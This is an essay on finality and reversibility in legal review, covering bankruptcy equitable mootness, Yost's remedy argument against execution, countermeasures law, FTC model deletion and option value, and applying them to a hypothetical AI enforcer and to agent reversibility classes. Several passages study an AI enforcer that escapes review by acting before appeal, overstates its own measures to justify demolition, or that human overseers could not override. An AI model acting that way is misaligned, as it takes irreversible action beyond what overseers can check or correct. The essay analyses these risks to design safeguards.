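Bankruptcy law has the most developed rules on when a court will decline to undo an act that it could undo. Under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, a company that cannot pay its debts may keep operating while it negotiates a reorganisation plan with its creditors. *On Bankruptcy Appeals* (Hunt, 2024) follows such a plan from the negotiations to the appeal.

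The creditors vote on the plan in groups, and a bankruptcy judge then decides whether it meets the legal requirements. The judge can confirm the plan over the objections of some creditors, and it binds them even if they receive only a fraction of what the company owes them. The plan is then automatically on hold for 14 days unless the judge waives the delay, which companies routinely request.

A creditor who thinks the judge made a legal mistake can appeal, but the appeal takes far longer than 14 days. To delay the plan beyond those 14 days, the creditor needs a stay, and must ordinarily ask the same judge who just approved the plan. Judges rarely grant one. Once the 14 days end, the company starts paying creditors and selling assets. Even in a complex case, the first payment is usually enough for a court to call the plan "substantially consummated".

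The company then asks the appeal court to dismiss the appeal. Courts list up to five factors, but Hunt reports that most reduce them to two questions. They ask whether the company has substantially carried out the plan and, if so, whether relief would fatally disrupt the plan or seriously harm outsiders who justifiably relied on it. If both answers are yes, the court dismisses the appeal, even if the creditor is plainly right about the law.

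According to Jones Day's *Third Circuit Largely Upholds Order Confirming Boy Scouts Chapter 11 Plan* (2025), most federal appeal courts apply largely similar tests. Under one version, courts also consider whether the creditor diligently tried to get a stay. This factor goes back to the 1981 case that began the doctrine, in which the appellants had neglected to pursue a stay and the court thought that undoing the plan would leave the bankruptcy court with an unmanageable situation. Courts later extended the doctrine to creditors who had tried everything to get a stay and failed.

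There are good reasons to protect people who rely on a confirmed plan. A supplier may have delivered goods to the reorganised company, or a bank may have lent it money, without taking part in the dispute. If an appeal could undo everything years later, suppliers and banks would charge more or refuse to deal, and a company that might have survived could fail. Congress has protected some transactions for this kind of reason. According to McDermott's *Third Circuit’s Mootness Debate Avoids Reversal of Confirmation Order*, an appeal court dismissed two abuse claimants' appeals in the Boy Scouts of America bankruptcy because the plan included a sale of insurance policies. The sale was in good faith and no court had stayed it, so the bankruptcy code barred a reversal that would affect its validity.

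That protection can defeat claimants who have a strong legal point, as it did in the Boy Scouts appeal. The American Bankruptcy Institute reads all three judges in that case as admitting that the plan conflicted with *Purdue*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling on what bankruptcy plans may do.

Judges have objected more strongly to equitable mootness than to the statutory protection of sales, because Congress never enacted the doctrine. In a 1996 dissent, Samuel Alito, then an appeal judge and now a Supreme Court justice, complained that his colleagues were refusing to hear live appeals in which they could plainly grant relief. A later court observed that if disturbing a plan would be dangerous, the dispute is still alive. In December 2024 another federal appeal court called the doctrine "pseudo-abstention" in a case about the mattress company Serta Simmons, ABI reports. It reversed the order confirming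 the plan even though this might cost some lenders millions of dollars. The court reasoned that the lenders were sophisticated parties and that it would not save them from the consequences of their own actions.

Hunt also argues that appeal judges have an incentive to dismiss, because they have heavy caseloads, many dislike bankruptcy work, and dismissing an appeal is much quicker than sorting out a plan that has already distributed millions of dollars. Creditors who never appeal lose as well, since they can no longer use the threat of an appeal to get better terms. Hunt would change the rules so that a creditor whose appeal is not frivolous could get a stay to prevent equitable mootness.

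### The Del Monte ruling

In a New Jersey bankruptcy case, Del Monte Foods, a maker of canned fruit and vegetables, sold its businesses and proposed a plan for distributing the proceeds. The judge confirmed the plan on 22 May 2026 over the objections of a minority group of lenders, who appealed five days later. Wittenberg (2026) reported in *Del Monte Minority Lenders Lose Bid To Pause Ch. 11 Plan* that the judge refused them a stay on 2 June.

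The lenders went to a higher court, arguing that without a stay the company would carry out the plan and their appeal would fail for equitable mootness. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *District Court Denies Stay of Del Monte Confirmation Order*, the district judge refused on 11 June. To get a stay, the lenders had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge held that the risk of equitable mootness was not enough by itself, noting that otherwise every creditor facing that risk would get a stay. He also doubted that the lenders would win, and hundreds of other creditors were waiting to be paid. The lenders had conceded that the company could recover the payments if the appeal succeeded.

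ElevenFlo's *Del Monte Foods Bankruptcy*, a page on a commercial blog, gives 13 June as the date the plan took effect, two days after that ruling. On 26 June the bankruptcy judge refused to send the case straight to the federal appeal court, so the appeal continued in the district court with the plan already in operation.

The district judge's reasoning is defensible if the payments are recoverable. But a court that accepts it when refusing a stay should apply the same reasoning when the company asks it to dismiss the appeal. If the creditors can repay the money, relief is still practical, and there is little reason to dismiss. It is unjust to the appellant if one judge refuses a stay because the harm can be repaired and another then refuses relief because it is too late to repair it.

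A system can reasonably refuse to stop most acts while an appeal is pending, or refuse to undo acts once others depend on them. If it does both, anyone who cannot get a stay loses the appeal. The Supreme Court avoided this in *Chafin* by letting the appeal continue after the child had left the country.

### A reason to hurry

Equitable mootness gives companies a reason to carry out their plans quickly. In a 2015 opinion that Hunt quotes, the judge Cheryl Krause observed that they now rush to do so in order to use the doctrine as a defence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plan is worth 50 units more to a company than the terms it would face after losing an appeal, and that rushing costs 10 units in extra fees and hasty sales but reliably ends the appeal. If the company has a 10% chance of losing, rushing saves it 5 units on average, which is less than the cost, so it would do better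 to wait. If the chance is 60%, rushing saves 30 units. Rushing is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing exceeds 20%, and the benefit grows as the company's legal arguments get weaker.

An AI enforcer might escape review without intending to. The Del Monte plan took effect 22 days after confirmation, and in that time two judges considered whether to stop it. An enforcer that acted within minutes of its finding would leave appellants no time to ask for a stay. A reviewer who applied the bankruptcy doctrine would then reward the enforcer for acting at its normal speed.

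The speed of enforcement matters less when the obstacle to reversing it is other people's reliance on the result. The enforcer could clear the settlement in a day, but the neighbouring community would need months to build houses and plant fields there. If the reviewer ruled within three weeks, it might find empty houses and a few survey markers, and giving back the land would harm almost no one. The time people take to rearrange their lives around the act matters more here, and an AI enforcer would not shorten it unless it also built the neighbours' houses.

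The reviewer could also consider what the neighbours knew. Someone who buys a house from a third owner without hearing of any dispute has a strong claim to keep it, but someone who builds on the land after public notice of the former residents' appeal takes a known risk, as the lenders did in the Serta Simmons case. If the reviewer listed every pending appeal in a public register, it could protect innocent buyers without letting the enforcer's allies defeat the residents by moving in quickly. The register would not help the laboratory's owners, because their loss does not depend on anyone else's reliance.

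### Finality with and without a hearing

If an enforcer demolishes a building before any hearing, the dispute over who should have it ends as effectively as it would with a final judgment. Some of Bator's reasons for ending review might seem to apply here. The parties can stop arguing, the reviewer saves time, and an enforcer might take more care if it knew no one could correct it than if it expected to be overruled.

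But Bator thought that a prisoner should lose the right to another hearing because he had already had a fair one. The laboratory's owners have had no hearing, so treating the enforcer's decision as final skips the step that, in Bator's view, justifies finality. A procedure also lets outsiders check whether the decider took extra care, for example by reading the evidence and the reasons. After a demolition, they have only the enforcer's own account and a site from which the best evidence may have gone.

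People can also still change a decision that is final only by rule. The prisoners whom DNA tests cleared were alive, and officials had kept the samples, so courts and legislatures could make exceptions to the rules that had closed their cases. A governor could also pardon them. No exception can bring back the cultures from a demolished laboratory. An execution is final in both ways, because it usually follows a trial and several appeals and cannot be reversed if new evidence appears. A good hearing makes a mistake less likely and gives the loser some reason to accept the result, but it does not make an irreversible act safe.

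The contrast is less sharp when the hearing is poor. Some people lose their appeals because their lawyers missed a deadline, and no court ever considers their arguments. They are in nearly the same position as the laboratory's owners, except that someone could still extend the deadline.

A hearing simulated by an AI enforcer would fall short of the fair chance Bator had in mind, because the staff may know facts that are not in the enforcer's data. Before demolishing the laboratory, the enforcer could spend a second simulating an advocate for the staff and weighing the best arguments that advocate could make, and it might claim that this was a hearing. The simulation would probably catch some errors, and a capable AI might argue the staff's side better than their own lawyer. But if the suspicious sample arrived in a mislabelled shipment and only a technician noticed, the simulation would not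 include that fact. A hearing that deserves to be final must at least give the technician time to hear of the accusation, find the delivery note and show it to someone.

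## The argument that an enforcer must be able to correct its mistakes

Even if the technician has time to look, the delivery note may turn up only after the demolition. An enforcer could accept that some of its mistakes will be beyond repair and try to make fewer of them. A stricter view is that it should never do anything it could not put right afterwards. The argument for the stricter view runs as follows:

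1. Every enforcer sometimes makes mistakes.
2. An enforcer that wrongs someone by mistake owes that person a remedy, so it may not act in a way that would make the remedy impossible.
3. Irreversible acts make the remedy impossible.
4. Therefore no enforcer may act irreversibly.

The philosopher Benjamin Yost has developed the fullest version of this argument, about the death penalty. In *Against Capital Punishment* (2019), he objects that courts make mistakes and can never correct a wrongful execution. He does not claim that execution is wrong in itself, and he presumes that a few offenders may deserve it.

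### Punishing under uncertainty

In *The Impermissibility of Execution*, Yost (2023) starts from what he calls the principle of remedy, which requires legal institutions to fix their mistakes. He argues that a state's commitment not to coerce people unjustly means nothing unless the state also tries to put things right when it fails.

Yost then argues that every capital trial is uncertain. By 2022, DNA tests had cleared 21 American prisoners who had been on death row. More than half of all the American prisoners whom DNA tests had cleared of murder had confessed. Some trials may leave no room for doubt, but he thinks nobody can reliably pick them out at the time. A technician who fakes a result also hides the fraud, and future technology may expose errors that nobody can detect today.

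Uncertainty alone does not rule out execution. Retributivists, who believe that offenders should get the punishment they deserve, can reply that imprisoning a murderer who deserves death is also a mistake. Yost answers that officials who have two equally good ways to pursue a legitimate aim must choose the one that intrudes less on people's lives. If a judge cannot tell whether death or life imprisonment fits the crime, both are equally good attempts at justice, so the judge must choose prison.

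The same reasoning could shorten every prison sentence. A judge who was unsure between twelve years and ten would choose ten, then eight, and eventually let everyone go. Yost uses the principle of remedy to avoid this result. Officials may risk punishing a prisoner somewhat too harshly because they can free the prisoner and pay compensation if they discover a mistake, but they may not take that risk with an execution, which they cannot remedy.

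If this is right, an enforcer that can restore more of what it destroys may act on weaker evidence. An AI enforcer that could rebuild a laboratory in a week, and had to do so whenever it lost an appeal, would have more freedom to demolish one than a government that needed two years to rebuild it.

Yost's argument applies even to a very accurate AI enforcer. Forethought, for example, wants nightwatchmen that would be unlikely to fail even once. But the argument does not require frequent errors, only that people cannot tell which of the enforcer's confident findings are wrong. An enforcer that relies on shipping records and laboratory samples can be misled by a forged record or a mislabelled sample, just as a court can.

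A reviewer of Yost's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls the claim that every trial is uncertain a stretch, since a trial of Hitler would surely have been an exception. The reviewer still favours a general ban on execution, because almost every trial is uncertain and keeping it for the rare clear cases would lead courts to use it in unclear ones. This defence relies on how human courts behave, so it would be weaker for an enforcer whose makers could show that it used irreversible acts only in clear cases.

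*Metis AI* (2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite. It argues that systems built to maximize expected value commit to irreversible acts too early, because they treat each decision as a single calculation and undervalue waiting for more information. This is true of a badly specified calculation, but expected-value reasoning can include the value of waiting, as it did in the earlier example of the copied crop files. The makers of an AI enforcer would need to test whether its reasoning included that value in practice.

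### Whether compensation is a remedy

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in 1984 that execution is no less revocable than prison. Yost (2011), in *The Irrevocability of Capital Punishment*, sets out Davis's reasoning. If revoking a punishment means returning people to exactly their earlier condition, nobody can revoke a month in prison, because nobody can give the month back. Opponents of execution who want to keep prisons therefore need a looser standard. Davis suggests that the authorities revoke a punishment if they compensate the person as fully as they can, provided the compensation is far from negligible, or if they do enough that the person would say the punishment had been worth it.

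Davis thinks that by that standard a state can sometimes revoke an execution. In Yost's example, a father with an incurable disease works two jobs to give his daughter a better life than his own. The state executes him for a murder he did not commit, then discovers the mistake, clears his name publicly and pays his daughter a million dollars. The father might well have accepted that exchange, since he was dying anyway and the money does more for his daughter than he could have.

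Some philosophers deny that anything can benefit a person who no longer exists. On one view, a harm or benefit has to change someone's body or mind, so the payment helps only the daughter. On another view, people have interests that outlast them, which is why they buy life insurance, and the payment advances one of the father's interests. Yost thinks the question is still open and does not want his case to depend on it.

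Yost replies that compensation, even if the dead can receive it, is only part of revoking a punishment. A state could pay an innocent prisoner generously and keep him in his cell without revoking his sentence. To revoke it, the state must also declare him innocent, stop punishing him and return control over his life, meaning his ability to pursue his own aims. He considers protecting that control one of the main purposes of law, so a state that wrongly takes it away must give it back, which it can do for the prisoner but not for the dead father.

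This answers Davis's claim that the two punishments are equally revocable, but the difference between them is smaller than it looks. A prisoner who dies of a heart attack before anyone discovers his innocence will never regain control either. According to the same book review, Yost responds that the sentence did not by its nature cause the death. That is a good answer for a week in jail but a weaker one for a life sentence, which officials intend to last until the prisoner dies. Life imprisonment gives officials decades to correct a mistake, but they may not find it in time.

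### Danger to other people

An enforcer that does too little can harm people uninvolved in the case. The critic imagines police who respond to a report of a gunman in a shopping mall and, in good faith, shoot the wrong man. The state owes him a remedy but cannot provide one because he is dead. If this makes the shooting wrong, the police could hardly ever justify using lethal force. Yost's book seems to accept killing in self-defence and war, and the critic asks how it can do so consistently.

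The 2011 article suggests an answer. Yost's version of the argument there is that institutions should abolish penalties they cannot correct unless there is no sufficiently similar alternative. Prison is an alternative to execution, and he later adds that the most secure American prisons stop murderers from doing further harm about as well as execution would. The police in the mall may have no such alternative. With this exception, the principle would forbid an irreversible act only when a reversible one would protect people about as well.

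With that exception, the argument no longer supports a complete ban on irreversible enforcement, and how much it forbids depends on the enforcer's alternatives. An AI enforcer with overwhelming force would have fewer excuses than the police for acting irreversibly. If it can disable an army's weapons without injuring anyone, it can probably also stop a laboratory from working without demolishing it. The laboratory's owners could then object to a demolition even if the enforcer was right to suspect them.

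Sometimes the enforcer can avoid one irreversible harm only by risking another, as in Sunstein's nuclear power example. If it leaves a guilty laboratory running and a plague escapes, the people who die cannot be compensated.

A supporter of the ban might reply that the laboratory, not the enforcer, would have killed those people, and that failing to prevent a wrong is less serious than committing one. This is plausible for a bystander, but an AI enforcer would not be one. The night watchman in the original proposal stops anyone from building a rival, so a community could not arrange equivalent protection for itself. If the enforcer then failed to stop a plague, the victims could complain that it took away their means of defence and did not protect them, and it would owe them a remedy too. When both options are irreversible, a duty never to make a remedy impossible forbids both and gives the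 enforcer no guidance.

Giving extra weight to irreversible harm does not settle the matter either. *Metis AI* cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who advised giving catastrophic outcomes disproportionate weight when they are irreversible. An enforcer that followed this advice might demolish the laboratory on slight evidence, because a plague is worse than the loss of a building.

A more workable approach is to give extra but finite weight to wrongs against innocent people. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Loosely following him, suppose the enforcer multiplies the harm of demolishing an innocent laboratory by ten, from 100 units to 1,000. Suppose also that it cannot seal the building, and that a guilty laboratory would do 40 units of harm during the appeal. Demolition is then the better choice only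 if the chance of guilt exceeds 1,000/1,040, or about 0.96, compared with 0.71 without the extra weight. A laboratory with a 0.8 chance of being guilty would therefore keep running until the reviewer ruled.

If a guilty laboratory would instead do 4,000 units of harm during the appeal, the threshold falls to 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. The enforcer would demolish the building even though its owners were probably innocent. Giving extra weight to the innocent therefore protects people accused of moderately dangerous things much better than people accused of catastrophic ones. An enforcer that overestimates the danger can also justify almost any demolition, so a reviewer would need to check the estimate of harm as carefully as the evidence of guilt.

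### From executions to laboratories and settlements

Irreversibility makes a remedy impossible in the case of execution largely because the person who should receive it is dead. The owners of a demolished laboratory are still alive, so the enforcer can clear their names, pay them and let them build again. This would give back most of the control over their lives that Yost cares about. His argument therefore supports a ban on demolitions much less strongly than a ban on execution, although the owners may never recover the study they were working on.

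Davis's test seems too generous to the enforcer. A scientist who has spent twenty years on a line of cultures might sincerely say that no payment would make losing it worthwhile. Davis would still count the demolition as revoked if the enforcer did everything it could and what it did was substantial. But the more thoroughly the enforcer destroyed the work, the less it could do afterwards, and so the less it would have to do to pass the test. It would be fairer to ask whether the owners could reasonably accept what they received.

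The settlement falls between the laboratory and the execution in how far the enforcer could correct a mistake. Each of the 2,000 residents is alive, can receive money and can make new plans, so each regains some control over their own life. But they also used to decide things together, such as how to run the school and who could build on the common land. If the community dissolves after the move, the enforcer may have no group to return that control to. This is a serious loss in a system meant to let communities live as they choose, though it is less complete than a death because the former residents can join or found other communities.

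Harm to individuals can also become irreversible during the appeal. An elderly resident who dies in temporary housing will never go home, even if the reviewer rules for the settlement a week later. Yost distinguishes what a penalty causes from what merely happens during it. That distinction would excuse the enforcer if the resident would have died at the same time at home, but not an enforcer that knew that moving frail people tends to shorten their lives.

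*Beyond Remediation* proposes ordinary remedies for harms from AI products that developers can repair, strict liability (a duty to pay even without fault) for irreversible harms that stay local, and precautions built into the technology for systemic harms. Under this scheme, an enforcer could demolish a single laboratory as long as it paid for its mistakes, while its design would prevent it from, for example, destroying a crop everywhere at once. This works fairly well for the laboratory, but a wrongful killing is also local, and if Yost is right, no payment can remedy it. A rule for enforcers would have to consider whether the victim could receive a remedy, as well as how far the harm spread.

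### Responsibility and the last word

Some writers want a special restriction on AI, whether or not a remedy is possible. Zafar argues that an AI should never have the last word where the harm could be irreversible, because it cannot bear responsibility, suffer a sanction or take part in "moral repair", the process by which a wrongdoer makes amends. His examples are decisions that could kill or permanently disable people, take away their freedom indefinitely, or permanently ruin an ecosystem. These would not obviously cover demolishing a laboratory or moving a settlement. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI goes further and calls for "final human determination" whenever the effects of a decision are irreversible or difficult to reverse.

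The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* explains that a computer might be unable to bear responsibility because responsibility requires a grasp of moral reasons, which a computer could know about but never fully understand. If a computer made a decision of its own, there would be nobody to hold responsible. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) considers the possibility that authority also requires the capacity for responsibility. An AI that gave orders would then resemble a small child bossing her older siblings, who may play along but have no obligation to obey. In that case, the settlement's residents would have no duty to move, even if the enforcer was strong enough to make them.

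The institution that runs an AI enforcer may be able to make amends for mistakes when the AI cannot. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) compares AI systems to the muscles and ligaments of an organisation. They increase what its human members can do, but responsibility remains entirely with those humans. If an AI enforcer demolished the wrong laboratory, the institution could apologise, pay the owners and dismiss the officials who set the AI's rules. Governments already work this way to some extent, since a wrongly convicted person usually claims compensation from the state, not the judge.

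This reply works well against the remedy argument, because Yost places the duty to correct mistakes on institutions, and an institution's ability to correct a decision does not depend on who made it. An institution can still remedy an AI's decision to seal a building, but it cannot remedy an execution ordered by a human minister. Requiring a human signature may therefore help prevent mistakes, but it does not help reverse them.

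The philosopher Susienka thinks an accountable institution is not enough. People who face a life sentence, or who lose cover for a life-saving treatment, deserve to have the decision made by someone who appreciates what is at stake for them. On this view, the enforcer would wrong the settlement's residents by moving them even if it read the boundary correctly and its operators paid for everything, because nobody who understands what it means to lose a home would have made the decision. This objection applies to correct decisions as well as mistaken ones, so even a perfect system of appeals would not remove it unless the appeal came before the move.

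Giving a human the final decision may also mean little in practice. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI, warns that limiting their choices can improve safety and accuracy but weaken their moral responsibility for the outcome. Its results also suggest that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. Overseers who do so may wrongly assume that the AI has already considered the ethics of its recommendation. An official with two minutes to approve or reject a demolition would be responsible mostly in a formal sense. The decision would be much more the official's own if they had time to question the evidence and the power to order the building sealed instead.

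The institution could also be responsible in name only. To make amends, it must have money, someone must be able to force it to pay, and it must be able to make the AI enforcer stop or rebuild. Rost doubts that human institutions could use a formal override against an AI that far outperforms them. If he is right, the institution could still apologise to the residents, but it could not make the enforcer let them go home.

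## Rules that allow only reversible measures before review

Under a *reversibility requirement*, the enforcer could act at once on its own finding, but it could take only measures that someone can undo until a reviewer had ruled. This would protect the settlement's residents from being moved before review if nobody could make the enforcer let them go home. The requirement is milder than a ban on all irreversible enforcement, because an enforcer that won the appeal could then demolish the laboratory.

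### Countermeasures and the Danube

States already accept a version of this rule when they enforce international law against each other. No world police force exists, so a wronged state may respond by withholding something it owes the wrongdoer, for example by freezing its assets or suspending its transit rights. Such a response, called a *countermeasure*, would normally be unlawful, and its purpose is to make the other state stop and repair the damage. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its Articles on State Responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international tribunals cite them as evidence of customary law.

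Article 49(3) says that countermeasures "shall, as far as possible, be taken in such a way as to permit ...". A state can unfreeze a bank account, for example, but it cannot easily return embassy furniture it has sold. The commission's commentary, reprinted in *Countermeasures*, traces the paragraph to the rule that a state suspending a treaty must do nothing in the meantime that would prevent the treaty from coming back into force.

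The commentary also says that the duty is "not absolute", because some effects can't be reversed. For example, if a state withholds a required notice of an activity, giving it afterwards is useless. "As far as possible" means that a state with several lawful and effective measures available should choose one that lets it resume its duties. If only one measure would work, the state can apparently use it even if some of its effects are permanent. But irreparable damage could turn the measure into a punishment, and countermeasures may not be used to punish.

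An AI enforcer under the same wording would have a large loophole if it judged for itself which measures were effective. It could report that sealing a building would not work and then demolish it, so the reviewer would have to check that claim as well as the finding of guilt. One safeguard in the articles against such self-serving judgment is that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it was mistaken about the original wrong, it may have committed a wrong itself, even if it acted in good faith.

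The wording also protects less than it seems to, because it requires only that the legal duty between the two states can resume. If one of them suspends a trade agreement and a foreign company goes bankrupt, the state can still restore the agreement, and the commentary treats the bankruptcy as a side effect that states cannot entirely avoid. In the case of the settlement, the enforcer would meet this test if it could start respecting the residents' right to the land again, even if their village was gone. To protect appellants, a rule would have to refer to what they can get back.

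The comparison with an AI enforcer has other limits. The articles exclude the use of force, so blowing up a laboratory could never be a lawful countermeasure, even if the damage could be reversed. They also deal mainly with a state that has itself been wronged, whereas an AI enforcer would usually act for other people. The commentary describes countermeasures that states take on behalf of others as controversial, and the practice as "embryonic".

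The best-known judgment on the subject concerns a joint system of locks and power plants that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned most of its share of the work. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia began building a substitute, known as Variant C, on its own territory. In October 1992 it dammed the river and diverted 80 to 90 percent of the water into the canal that fed its Gabčíkovo power plant. Slovakia, which inherited the project, defended the diversion before the International Court of Justice, partly as a countermeasure.

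In *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*, the Court found that Hungary had acted wrongfully, but that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was still unlawful. The diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a river that belonged to both countries. The Court added that a countermeasure must also be reversible, but said it did not need to decide whether the diversion met this condition, so the judgment does not show how a court would apply it.

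The Court's ruling on the building work is more useful for designing an enforcer. It held that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build on its own territory from November 1991, because it could have abandoned the works if the two sides had reached an agreement. The works "did not predetermine the final decision", but closing the river did. By analogy, an enforcer could build temporary housing for the settlement's residents while their appeal was pending, but could not move anyone into it. The weakness of this approach is that preparation can influence a decision without legally determining it, as Breyer pointed out about nearly finished projects.

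An enforcer may also describe its own acts too generously. In an opinion published with the International Court of Justice's (1997) judgment, a judge who thought the diversion was a legitimate countermeasure reported Slovakia's view that it was "lawful, temporary and reversible". Engineers could have reopened the river, but the dam still diverts it nearly three decades after the judgment. A reversible measure may last indefinitely if nobody has a duty to undo it by a certain date.

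### Sealing, escrow and restriction

A reversibility requirement is practical only if the enforcer has reversible measures that work. In the laboratory case it can seal the building, but someone acceptable to both sides would have to maintain it, because cultures die if the freezers fail or nobody feeds them. The staff and the reviewer's experts would need supervised access to take samples. The seal would also need an end date, so that the reviewer had to rule or the enforcer had to justify an extension before the cultures were lost. The 5 units of harm that a guilty laboratory could still do under seal might come from samples the staff had already moved elsewhere.

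For the crop, the enforcer could place the seeds and design files in *escrow*, where a third party holds them and releases them only on agreed conditions. The custodian could encrypt the files so that opening them requires two keys, one held by the growers and the other by the reviewer. Seeds need more care because they lose the ability to sprout over time, so the custodian may have to grow a new generation under containment.

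Unlike destruction, escrow leaves a copy that someone could steal. In the earlier example, the plant had a 0.3 chance of being harmless, and keeping a copy was worth at most 30 units. If a harmful plant would do 1,000 units of damage after a leak, the expected damage is 700 units (0.7 × 1,000) times the chance of a leak, so escrow is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 4 percent. Under either policy, the enforcer would have to find every other copy, since a single hidden file would defeat both.

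Reversible measures are easiest to find for the settlement, because nobody is in danger while the reviewer studies the boundary. The enforcer could leave the residents where they are, ban both communities from building anything new on the disputed land, stop newcomers from moving in and record who uses which fields. If the neighbours turn out to own the land, someone can pay them rent for the months they lost the use of it.

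Restrictions can amount to removal, however. If the enforcer forbade the residents to plant crops, many might have to leave before winter without ever being ordered to move. The reviewer would need to examine how the restrictions had affected the village, including how many people had left since they began.

### Deleting a model or storing it

American regulators have already had to choose between destroying a technology and locking it away. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sometimes orders companies to delete AI models built with data they should not have had. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the first such order came in 2019 against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and covered any algorithms that came even partly from the consumer data at issue. In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum, which made a photo app, 90 days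 to delete face data it had created without users' express consent and every model it had developed using their biometric information.

A company that must give up a model could store it instead of deleting it. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), an analysis of copyright law, discusses this option for models that infringe copyright. It explains that if a court has already permanently banned the use of a model, ordering its destruction does little more than make the ban irreversible. A stored model could come back into use if the law changed or the copyright owners agreed to license it, while deletion would waste all the computation that went into training it.

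Everalbum agreed to its order in a settlement, so the deletion did not defeat an appeal. A company contesting a deletion order would be much closer to the growers' position. If it deleted the model and then won, it would have to pay to train the model again, and could do so only if it still had the data. If it handed the model to a custodian instead, it would lose only the use of the model during the appeal.

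*Position* (2026) makes a serious case for deletion, arguing that companies will keep taking data unlawfully if the worst they face is a penalty they can afford. A company that deletes the data but keeps the trained model keeps most of the benefit, so the remedy has to reach the model. This is a good objection to leaving the model with the company, but a weaker one to escrow, which also takes the model away. Under escrow, the remaining incentive to take data unlawfully is the chance of getting the model back, and a company should have that chance if it might be innocent.

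Deletion and escrow are both hard to verify. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the Everalbum order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted everything, and that a court issuing a single deletion order may lack the access or expertise to check. Models are files, so a company might have copies or modified versions elsewhere. An AI enforcer might be much better than the FTC at finding them, which would make both remedies safer.

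Several legal scholars want regulators to use deletion more sparingly. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, argues that deletion can be grossly disproportionate because it may destroy a whole model even if the unlawful data contributed almost nothing. He would have courts weigh the hardship on each side and consider more tailored alternatives. Christina Lee, in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, observes that regulators first ordered deletion because of how a company had made a model, and now also seek it because of how someone uses one. She concludes that deletion is often the wrong remedy. If the harm comes from use, a ban on the harmful use may be enough.

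The FTC may be losing interest in deletion too. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a separate reason to prefer measures like escrow and sealing, one that doesn't depend on a right to a remedy. Arrow and Fisher made the argument in 1974, and the French economist Claude Henry made a similar one the same year. A planner who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average and then picks the best option ignores option value and will choose irreversible options too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

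In the invented laboratory example, demolishing the building at once has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, as before. Sealing it causes a loss of 3 in every case, and a guilty laboratory still does 5 units of harm under seal. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the expected loss from sealing is 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is 13 units lower.

Now suppose the reviewer errs at rate *e*, whether the laboratory is guilty or innocent. Wrongly releasing a guilty laboratory causes a loss of 500, which adds 0.8 × 500 × *e* = 400*e* to the expected loss. Wrongly demolishing an innocent one causes a loss of 100, which adds 0.2 × 100 × *e* = 20*e*. The total expected loss from sealing is therefore 7 + 420*e*, and sealing is better than demolition only if 420*e* is less than 13, which requires an error rate below about 3.1 percent. If the reviewer were right 95 percent of the time, the expected loss from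 sealing would be 28, and sealing would be worse than demolition.

The limit is this strict because the loss from releasing a guilty laboratory accounts for 400 of the 420. The reviewer can reduce that loss by being reluctant to release. Suppose it wrongly releases only 1 percent of guilty laboratories and, as a result, wrongly condemns 30 percent of innocent ones. The loss from sealing is then 7 + 4 + 6 = 17, which is better than demolition. This is harsh on the innocent staff who are wrongly condemned, but if the enforcer demolished every laboratory at once, all the innocent staff would be.

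Regular inspections after a release can also make it easier to reverse. They might catch a guilty laboratory early and reduce the harm of the mistake from 500 to 100. The reviewer could then be wrong up to 13 percent of the time before sealing became the worse choice. The table shows how this limit moves when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the invented figures | Loss from demolishing at once | Loss from sealing, with a perfect reviewer | Error rate below which sealing is better |
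|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 7 | 3.1% |
| Chance of guilt is 0.5 | 50 | 5.5 | 14.8% |
| Chance of guilt is 0.95 | 5 | 7.75 | Never better |
| Wrongful release costs 100 | 20 | 7 | 13% |
| Guilty laboratory does 20 under seal | 20 | 19 | 0.2% |
| Harm to the innocent counts tenfold | 200 | 7 | 32% |

The quality of the seal matters almost as much as the harm from a wrongful release. If a guilty laboratory can do 20 units of harm under seal instead of 5, waiting is barely justified even with a very good reviewer. When the chance of guilt is 0.95, sealing is worse than acting immediately even with a perfect reviewer, because so few laboratories are innocent that the benefit of sparing them is smaller than the harm from sealing every laboratory.

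The economic argument therefore supports sealing in many cases, but not a rule that always requires it. Such a rule needs a further reason, such as giving extra weight to the innocent, as in Blackstone's saying. With a tenfold weight, sealing would be better even at a 0.95 chance of guilt, provided that the reviewer erred less than about 8 percent of the time. Another reason is that the enforcer supplies the figures and may be overconfident. If it reports 0.95 when the true chance is 0.5, a rule that requires sealing prevents many wrongful demolitions.

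Sealing also makes the reviewer more accurate. The calculation treats *e* as fixed, but a reviewer who can test the freezer's contents should err far less often than one who has only shipping records.

### Reversibility rules for software agents

Companies already use AI agents that edit files, send messages and change databases, and users sometimes find the agents' mistakes afterwards. Some researchers have therefore started to write reversibility requirements into software. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions an agent can take into five classes and suggests how much freedom the agent should have in each.

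| Class | What happens if the action was a mistake | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there before | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
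| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone |

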